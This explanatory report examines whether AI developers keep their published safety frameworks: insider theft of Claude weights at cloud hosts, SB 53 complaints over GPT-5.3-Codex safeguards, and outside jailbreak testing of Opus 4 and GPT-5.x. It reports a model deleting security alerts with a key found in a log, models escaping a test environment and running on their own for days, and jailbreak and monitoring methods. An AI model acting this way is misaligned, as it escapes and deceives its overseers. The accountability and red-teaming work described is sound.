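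Karnofsky defended his reading partly with a page he found when he looked up "insider risk". The page, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, seemed to him to support a meaning that covers more than employees. He also found the category natural because people with authorized access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and a company already has selfish reasons to keep their number small and to vet them.

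Neither side could settle the matter by citing outside usage. One participant searched RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Anthropic's policy lists as guidance to follow where appropriate. One phrase in it gives company employees as an example of an insider threat, which suggests there could be others, but nearly every other passage on insiders mentions only employees. Habryka said he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that none outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's meaning natural. He also gave the policy to two AI models, Claude and Google's Gemini, and both gave answers that supported his reading. These checks show how an outsider is likely to understand the text, which matters for a public commitment, but not what Anthropic's drafters meant.

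Version 2.2 of the policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", and Habryka pointed out that executives who run data centers clearly have that. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the policy was worded that way.

The discussion produced three possible meanings of "insider", which differ in who they cover. Suppose three people each try to steal the weights: an Anthropic engineer who can request access to them, a technician who services a cloud host's machines but has no permission to open the weights, and an executive at the host who orders a theft.

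| Who tries to steal the weights | If insiders are only Anthropic's own staff | If insiders are anyone with access to the machines | If insiders are anyone authorized to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Data center technician | Covered, if working for a listed group such as a corporate espionage team | Not covered | Covered |
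| Cloud executive | Covered, as the head of a corporate espionage team | Not covered | Covered, unless the host has given the executive authorized access |

A person is "covered" here if Anthropic had to be highly protected against them before releasing Claude Opus 4. The May change excluded the engineer, whichever meaning applies. The meanings differ only for people at the hosts.

The reading in the middle column would best defend Anthropic against Habryka's argument, but Karnofsky did not hold it. He wrote that he thought of partners' employees as in scope if they had physical access but not authorized access. On his reading, Anthropic had promised to stop the technician and probably most executives. His impression was that the company was "highly protected" against the groups in scope, but he added that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic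 had vetted its partners' controls.

Karnofsky first said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope, but his clarification brought much of it back in. Premise 1 therefore held up better than either man's opening position would suggest, and the dispute moved to premise 4, which concerns whether people with physical access could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult, though he was not confident. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was well protected, and wrote that he didn't know how to take the discussion further.

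The two also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka understood Karnofsky's original definition to include 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100 from reading the policy. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorized access, and that more people would have it inside Anthropic than outside. Habryka later lowered his estimate of how many people had both the opportunity and a motive, to hundreds or perhaps only tens. These are all personal guesses, and Anthropic has not published a count for its partners or its own staff.

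### Whether physical access is enough

Another commenter disputed premises 3 and 4, citing Amazon as an example. Amazon's cloud servers run on Nitro, a system of custom hardware and software that Amazon describes as having "zero operator access". According to the commenter, this means that no Amazon employee, however senior, has any way to access customers' data. The restrictions are built into the hardware, and no master account can override them, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. The commenter concluded that Habryka had confused physical proximity to a machine with access to its data, and that any competently run cloud company would have similar protections.

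Habryka accepted that an executive could not simply walk up to a server and take the weights, but he replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. He again cited Anthropic's confidential inference paper, arguing that the company would not have described what data centers still needed to resist physical attacks if they already resisted them. He guessed that a mildly sophisticated team with unrestricted access to a typical rack running Claude could read the weights unencrypted.

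The commenter's evidence about Nitro suggests that one dishonest technician at Amazon, using the tools the job provides, would fail to take the weights. It is weaker evidence that a senior executive would fail, because Amazon designed the system, makes the hardware and controls the updates, so the safeguards do not bind the company in the same way they bind its staff. An executive would still need help from skilled engineers, any of whom might refuse or report it. This is probably a bigger obstacle than the hardware, but Anthropic does not control it. The evidence also concerns only one of the three hosts, and Habryka's conclusion would hold if any one of them could take the weights.

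In a separate discussion of the same claim, a skeptic objected that companies often run sensitive work on hosts they cannot fully verify, and compensate with other technical and non-technical controls, such as checks on the host's security procedures. The skeptic said nobody had shown those controls to be insufficient. The skeptic also argued that the weights probably ran in a locked-down part of the machine that received decryption keys only when needed, and that the cloud companies presumably knew how to stop insiders because they also ran classified systems for the US government.

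Habryka had partly anticipated the last point, arguing that Claude is sold in so many regions that it must run in ordinary data centers, which lack the extensive precautions of high-security government ones. The rest of the objection has some force, because the standard requires high protection, not a guarantee. An attack can be physically possible but so slow, conspicuous or dependent on accomplices that a reasonable auditor would still call the weights highly protected.

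However, the skeptic was asking critics to prove a weakness in controls they cannot see. The policy places the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to document the protections in its partners' environments. If Anthropic did this properly, there is a document describing what would stop a host's staff from copying the weights. Anthropic's executives and board could read it, but neither Habryka nor his critics could.

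Habryka put a separate worry about Microsoft in a postscript because he was "really not confident" of it. He understood Microsoft's data centers to be substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now reach Claude's weights there. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had prompted Habryka to publish by expressing concern about the new partnership.

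The accusation in the postscript is the more serious of the two. An outside criminal gang that breaks into Microsoft is in scope however "insider" is defined, so the May change does not answer it. Habryka also gave less evidence for this accusation, citing only Microsoft's general reputation. Clinton's statement that Anthropic had made no exceptions for any of the named hosts answers it more directly than it answered the main argument, though readers had to take his word for it.

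### Whether a host would try

Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of stealing Claude, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He offered no data for either figure, and he did not claim that any host had tried to steal Claude or was planning to. He said such a theft would be an enormous scandal but not an unprecedented one, and compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

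The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought even this was far too high. He argued on X that a theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed the gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which at least 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights made Microsoft at least 10% more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was below 10%.

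Taken at exactly 30%, 10 percentage points and 10%, the numbers favor theft only if getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1), and a 10% chance of losing 30% would cancel it. Shareholders' losses also leave out the prison sentences that the people making the decision would face. The hosts have other reasons to hold back. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic and is a major provider of the computing that runs Claude, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* noted in 2026, so it would be damaging its own investment and robbing a large customer.

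Hodak and Karnofsky were probably right that an attempt was very unlikely. That matters more for how dangerous the arrangement was than for whether Anthropic was keeping its promise. As Habryka pointed out, the policy lists classes of attacker that Anthropic will withstand, and does not limit the promise to those with a strong motive. He added that if the list includes corporate espionage teams, it would be strange to exclude those at the companies with the most to gain from the weights and the easiest access to them.

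Karnofsky's better argument was that a theft by Google would not appreciably add to the threat that mainly concerned him at this level of capability, which was individuals or small groups of terrorists. He thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. Habryka called this reasonable and agreed that choosing not to defend against major American competitors was fine, but he wanted that choice stated in the policy.

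### Whether the policy binds the company

The two men disagreed less about safety than the title of Habryka's post suggests. Habryka wrote that he did not consider Anthropic's practice especially reckless, and did not even know whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world. He had long thought the company's security commitments were unrealistically demanding. He was concerned with "the RSP meaning anything at all". He already believed the policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic would prioritize, and he wanted this to become common knowledge so that people would work on forms of governance that do not depend on companies enforcing their own rules.

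He proposed three fixes, in order of preference. Anthropic could write an explicit exception for major computing providers, replace "insider" with another word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the term clearly. Any of these would have been easy for the company, because none required it to reveal a security control. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clarified or revised. He added that the policy probably contained too much specific detail, since it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter most.

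Anthropic's later policy is closer to that lesson than to Habryka's proposals. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers show that stealing the weights would not make individuals or relatively small teams much more dangerous, and it suggests precautions against "opportunistic theft". This is close to Karnofsky's account of the threat.

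At a higher threshold, for models that can automate AI research, the same document recommends much stronger security, but adds that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime existed, this exception would cover Google and Microsoft. The document also refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which implies that some insiders are not employees, but it does not say whether these include a host's staff.

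Anthropic now depends on more hosts. In *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*, Ojha lists custom data centers from Fluidstack and SpaceX's Colossus 1 alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each new host that runs Claude raises the questions that Clinton could not answer in public about who there has authorized access to the weights and what would stop others there from taking them. But the version 3.4 entry for known chemical and biological weapons no longer names corporate espionage teams, so a critic repeating Habryka's argument under that entry could not rely on his first premise.

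## Watchdog complaints that a company broke its own published framework

Greenblatt and Habryka both suspected Anthropic of breaking its own policy, but no outside authority had the power to decide whether it had. California created such an authority with SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models and took effect in January 2026. A company that breaks its own safety framework now risks a fine. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework.

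### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the companies, but it requires each large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The word "implement" matters because a company could otherwise publish a policy and ignore it. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that companies must follow their frameworks, which have to cover incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

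According to the law firm Mayer Brown, developers must also publish a report before offering a new frontier model to third parties. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to check how a company manages a model it uses only in-house.

The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The exemption applies only to statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape a penalty for claiming to comply but still face one for failing to comply.

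The state Attorney General enforces the law and may seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but a watchdog group that thinks a company broke its framework can only publish its case and hope the Attorney General acts.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High capability in cybersecurity. Days later the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires at that level.

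The complaint concerns safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. These are separate from safeguards against misuse or theft of the weights, and the complaint did not challenge OpenAI's finding that its misuse safeguards were adequate. The case is still relevant to such findings because it concerns how much evidence a company needs before deciding that one of its own requirements does not apply.

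OpenAI's framework lists four measures for models with High cybersecurity capability. One is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The words "in conjunction with", on which OpenAI's defense depends, are in a neighboring column that describes the risks. There OpenAI warns about models that could get around its monitoring or break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. If such a model also had long-range autonomy, the company could lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

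Before the complaint, OpenAI had written in the system card published with the model that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this judgment, and that OpenAI was confident it was complying with SB 53.

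This interpretation mattered because OpenAI did not claim to meet the requirement. The company had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

### Two readings of the clause

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Calvin was not a neutral reader, since the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* names Encode among the three organizations behind SB 53. But the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler had reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings.

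The framework's wording favors the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI limited the requirement to large-scale internal deployment and could have added autonomy as a second condition in the same line, but did not.

In its framework, OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI would have had little reason to list it if a lack of autonomy removed the need for safeguards.

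OpenAI's reading partly fits the clause's purpose, though. The sentence about autonomy is that entry's only explanation of why a model that is good at hacking would need safeguards against its own misbehavior. OpenAI calls the listed measures "guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework it instructs staff to start with the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm and then choose safeguards for each. A model that cannot act alone for long may have no plausible way to cause this particular harm.

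A separate entry on long-range autonomy also gives OpenAI some support. As a potential response to that ability, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment report for models with High capability in any area. This makes most sense as a rule for models that are already autonomous, but read literally it would require a report for every High model, including those OpenAI had already rated High for biology.

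The Midas Project's reading of the framework is better than OpenAI's, but the main practical difference is that it would have required OpenAI to present and defend its evidence of limited autonomy in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI's reading allowed the company to skip the report because it had not found enough autonomy to require one.

### Whether OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it relied on the absence of evidence, while admitting that it had no robust test or threshold. It used proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. Under the cybersecurity standard, OpenAI would have needed to rule out autonomy before dropping the safeguards.

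OpenAI could reply that its framework does not require it to treat cybersecurity and long-range autonomy equally. It tracks cybersecurity against formal thresholds, but it had classed long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, and it lets its experts weigh all the evidence. That may be enough to defend its compliance. But on OpenAI's reading, a safeguard depended on a measurement that the company still could not make reliably ten months after it published the framework.

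The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the field on benchmarks of autonomous work. Several results in the system card also suggest considerable autonomy:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis.
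- In a simulated attack on a computer network, the model set off alerts that blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task by a route that OpenAI had not intended.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave it 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do harm.

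Other results support OpenAI. In a test by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and Apollo explicitly told the model to commit sabotage in short tasks. Apollo also found only a little covert deception.

These results do not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But they are mixed enough that OpenAI should have been required to argue the point in a report, particularly since OpenAI itself said that neither its tests nor its monitoring was adequate.

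### What happened after the complaint

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), published in July, again reported each side's arguments in the dispute but no decision by the state.

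By then OpenAI's defense was harder to make. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment and reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that at least one of them clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. (He also thought the models had reached the framework's Critical level, a separate dispute.) OpenAI already treated one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so that model appeared to meet both conditions. The incident is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, but it suggests that the autonomy condition could exempt OpenAI's models for only a few months.

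In February, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in a future version of the framework. On August 18, it still said that it "will evolve" the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a new model under the framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed written safety arguments for frontier training runs and said that a framework to formalize them was in progress. The promised clarification had apparently not appeared by then.

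OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the text of its framework. By August it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools during training or evaluation. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use by Astra, which it thought might have Critical cyber capability.

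These rules depend on how capable a model is and do not require a separate finding of long-range autonomy. They are closer to the Midas Project's reading of the old clause than to OpenAI's. They are also better, because staff can apply them without first working out how to measure autonomy. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring as its measures for internal deployment.

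### Separate documents for the law

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it, in place of the Preparedness Framework, as the document SB 53 requires. The new framework has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model but does not attach specific safeguards to them. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. The new framework does not repeat the requirement for High-standard misalignment safeguards.

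OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A critic who now catches OpenAI breaking the Preparedness Framework would therefore have a harder legal case to make than the Midas Project had in February. They would need to show that OpenAI had also broken the newer, vaguer document, or had made misleading statements.

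Anthropic did something similar before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher reported that it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. She objected that this makes only the vague promises enforceable. Companies have an understandable reason for the split, since legal penalties for breaking detailed promises discourage them from making any. But outsiders then get little legal help with the promises they can check.

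Even a clear violation might cost OpenAI little. Gallagher compared the maximum penalty, $1 million, with the company's valuation of $730 billion. Bad publicity or the threat of tougher laws would probably worry the company more than the fine.

### Complaints about Google and xAI

The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other developers. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". After a February 2026 update, Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 model, scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations.

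A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The timing is consistent with that inference but does not prove it, and Google may have done adequate tests without publishing them.

The case against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is simpler because its framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The precise threshold left no room to argue about the result, but xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

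### The missing discussion of Claude Mythos's risks

In April 2026, the LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accused Anthropic of missing a deadline in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Claude Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessors that Anthropic decided not to release it generally and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

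The complaint is about a late document rather than a missing safeguard. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos, covering dangers such as a model altering the results of safety research, on April 7, the same day it announced the model. But it said many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks.

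Whether the discussion was late depends on the meaning of "public deployment", which the policy doesn't define. Anthropic's system card cited the publication rule when explaining the release decision, which suggests that the company regarded the April 7 release as public. But that release extended access to only about 40 more organizations. The post found no principled reason to count their access as public but not the earlier access for launch partners such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

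A commenter named Rohin, who does not work at Anthropic, replied that "public" naturally means open to the general public, which Mythos was not. On this reading, Anthropic had no deadline to miss. He thought the wording in the system card was probably careless, perhaps copied from an earlier card or drafted when Anthropic still planned a general release. Another commenter dismissed this defense, saying that companies should stop making ambiguous promises if they don't want to be held to ones they never intended.

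Rohin's definition is the more ordinary one, but under it the policy would have rules for models used only inside Anthropic and for models open to everyone, but none for a powerful model that Anthropic shares with dozens of companies. The author's charge is therefore plausible, though it depends heavily on one paragraph of the system card.

The author made a weaker argument about Anthropic's internal use of Mythos, which began on February 24, 42 days before the discussion appeared. The policy allows 30 days, but they start only when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public models. Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than before, and it is unclear whether that counts as significant. The policy also sets no deadline for the determination, so Anthropic could use a model for months before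 making it and still publish on time.

The author thought all this mattered little for catastrophic risk, but worried that a company that struggles with simple checklists would do worse with harder judgments. The author proposed counting any deployment outside Anthropic as public, and requiring the company to decide whether a model is covered before using it internally. That decision draws on tests of whether the model might sabotage its developer's work, so a company that postpones the decision may be relying on a model whose trustworthiness it has not yet assessed.

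## Attempts by outside testers to defeat misuse safeguards

Outside testers can learn more about whether a company's safeguards work by attacking them than critics can by comparing the company's conduct with its own documents. That comparison can reveal a broken rule but says little about how well the safeguards work. Some testers attacked Claude Opus 4 within days of Anthropic's first ASL-3 declaration, and people have argued ever since about how much a successful attack proves.

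### One harmful answer and sustained help

A single forbidden answer from a chatbot is hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Davies (2025) explained in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team there looks for universal jailbreaks that keep producing accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a dangerous project would need, rather than one-off toxic replies.

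Developers also design their safeguards mainly to prevent sustained help with misuse. When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 measures, it wrote that they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular requests, or to keep people from learning single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar argument. OpenAI hypothesizes that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and bans would hinder them even if the safeguards missed a few answers. It expects a hacker to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and argues that if each one required its own jailbreak, the effort required would grow exponentially.

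That last claim is true only if a failed attempt sets the attacker back badly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each attempt at a step gets past the safeguards 90% of the time. An attacker who can retry freely will need about 111 attempts, which would hardly deter them. But if the company permanently bans the attacker after the first failure, ending the project, the chance of finishing is about 1 in 38,000. The argument therefore depends at least as much on detecting and banning people as on blocking individual answers.

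### FAR.AI's tests of Claude Opus 4

Soon after Opus 4 came out, the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced that it had bypassed the model's safeguards after about six hours of work. The model had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny had also extracted chemical-weapon content.

An Anthropic employee replied that both attacks were outside the company's strongest protections, which covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had said in the footnote that set this limit that it thought such weapons accounted for the vast majority of the risk, and it was considering whether to cover some other threats. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had added the footnote after the attacks, but found it in the earliest archived copies of the page.

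A FAR.AI researcher later accepted the correction, saying that the team had missed the footnote when it wrote its public thread and had not meant to mislead anyone.

The six-hour bypass therefore doesn't show that the new classifiers failed within their intended scope, but it raises a question about how Anthropic chose that scope. The capability threshold that led to ASL-3 also covers chemical weapons, which Anthropic chose to leave under weaker protection. That may have been a sensible way to allocate effort, but outsiders cannot judge it without the threat models that Anthropic withheld. FAR.AI's complaint would have been stronger if it had challenged that choice directly.

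FAR.AI then found a bypass that worked for biology, which the researcher estimated took roughly 40 person-hours. FAR.AI reported the flaw and Anthropic patched it. The researcher described the attack as a general method that could extract information in a range of settings, and did not know how likely other such flaws were.

FAR.AI's result is much better evidence about the ASL-3 safeguards, because the attack was in scope and apparently broad. It is also roughly in line with Anthropic's own results. The four people who fully beat the classifiers in its public challenge spent an estimated 50 hours on average. The systems and questions differed, so the match may be partly luck, but FAR.AI's result does not suggest that Anthropic had badly overstated how hard its safeguards were to beat.

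FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) called the flaws it had found in Opus 4 and GPT-5 "critical vulnerabilities" and described working with both developers to mitigate them. It gave no figures for how many questions the Opus 4 attack unlocked, how accurate the answers were, or how long the patch took. It also did not mention whether Anthropic's monitoring had noticed the attack before FAR.AI reported it.

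### GPT-5 before its release

FAR.AI tested GPT-5 in cooperation with OpenAI. It found the safeguards against weapons misuse stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3, but it still bypassed all the real-time safeguards, which act during a conversation. OpenAI mitigated the flaw before releasing the model to the public.

This flaw was less dangerous than the one in Opus 4's biology safeguards because the public never had access to the version of GPT-5 that FAR.AI broke. Opus 4 was already on sale, so a malicious user could have found its bypass first. But a fix made before release is harder for outsiders to check. FAR.AI put off publishing further details until after a disclosure period, and it was still talking to OpenAI about strengthening the safeguards.

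UK AISI began attacking GPT-5's and ChatGPT Agent's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The testers received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off account bans for them. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the system between rounds of attack.

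UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports to OpenAI. Some described faults in the product's configuration that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws through engineering, and addressed others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers.

By the end of testing, according to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. UK AISI inferred that monitoring would likely catch a malicious user trying to develop such an attack, and that OpenAI would eventually ban them. This inference is reasonable, but the test could not confirm it because bans were turned off. To be effective, a ban also has to come before the attacker has a working method and be hard to evade with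 a new account.

### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It therefore measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find such a jailbreak. The table combines times from that report and from Davies with a later result for GPT-5.5, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, and one for GPT-5.6, from OpenAI's system card.

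| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biology | 10 minutes, using a publicly known attack |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours, using a new attack |
| Unnamed model tested on several types of misuse | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
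| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The first two rows show a roughly fortyfold increase, which UK AISI attributes to companies spending more effort on defense. Greater capability alone did not make models much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Robustness also varied between companies. Davies reported that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for some recent models and five hours for others.

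Davies called the time an attack takes "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and he noted that his team's methods had grown more sophisticated as the defenses improved. UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts. It also cautioned that a model's compliance does not show that its answers are correct or that a novice could use them.

The cybersecurity results from 2026 are less encouraging. The Decoder reported that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked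 to reproduce and mitigate the attacks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI nonetheless judged the safeguards sufficient for general release. It pointed out that UK AISI had information no real attacker would have, including the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. This must have sped up the work, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

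Later that month, FAR.AI published a result for the same model that looks very different. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimated what finding one would cost an attacker with the same tools:

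- **Grok 4.5:** $58 for an attack that worked in every area tested, and $24 for cybersecurity alone.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro:** less than $300.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5:** no universal jailbreak found, and an estimated cost of more than $14,000 if one exists.

(Bypasses of Fable 5 led to a separate dispute, and Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.)

Both results for GPT-5.6 can be right. UK AISI used experts who could see the defenses, and before releasing the model, OpenAI worked on the attacks they reported. FAR.AI simulated a low-effort attacker using mostly known methods. It wrote that real expertise produced ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models, and that its ranking was "not a certificate of safety". GPT-5.6's safeguards seem good against known attacks and considerably weaker against specialists who invent new ones.

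OpenAI reported better results for its next flagship. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private testing organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which consider how much blocked behavior an attack unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and it added mitigations for them. But OpenAI's account of outside safeguard testing includes no jailbreak test by UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better safeguards and how much from different testers.

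### Whether ten hours would stop a weapons project

In a 2026 online discussion, one critic argued that skilled people could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of work. Building a biological weapon takes vastly longer, so the critic thought anyone serious about it would hardly notice the delay. The critic saw at least a 75% chance that jailbreaking would remain no more than a moderate obstacle.

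Anthropic assumes that an attacker has up to a year. Ten hours is about 0.5% of one person's working year, and even the 40 hours that FAR.AI spent on biology is 2%. The critic allowed that Anthropic might still be meeting its ASL-3 commitments. If so, the problem is that a company can meet them while doing little to hinder a determined attacker.

Other participants made three replies. In the first, one participant noted that the critic's main example was FAR.AI's chemical-weapon bypass and wrote that biology was better guarded, especially by the much improved classifiers of 2026. The critic conceded that this might be right. FAR.AI needed 40 hours to bypass the biology safeguards, which supports the reply, as does the gap UK AISI found between biology and other misuse of the same model. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are also consistent with it. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's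 monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological material and 80.6% of the cyber material.

Even stronger safeguards may take only a few hours to defeat. UK AISI's experts needed between five and just over seven hours for the two better-defended models in the table, less than the critic's ten. Newer classifiers may well have increased that time. Pliny claimed to have gotten past them when someone in the discussion asked, but that person was not sure the example counted.

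The defender of the classifiers also conceded that developers' focus on universal jailbreaks is hard to justify against a group with its own jailbreaking expert. A team working on one pathogen can write a new jailbreak for each problem it meets, which may be easier than finding one that works on every forbidden topic.

Monitoring is the best defense against attackers who have to find a new jailbreak for every problem. Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and each gives the company a chance to notice. These attackers will fail far more often than attackers with a universal jailbreak, so the company is more likely to notice them. UK AISI's experience with GPT-5 supports this, since even its experts set off many flags. Monitoring would be a weak defense if attackers could keep opening new accounts or if the company was slow to review its alerts.

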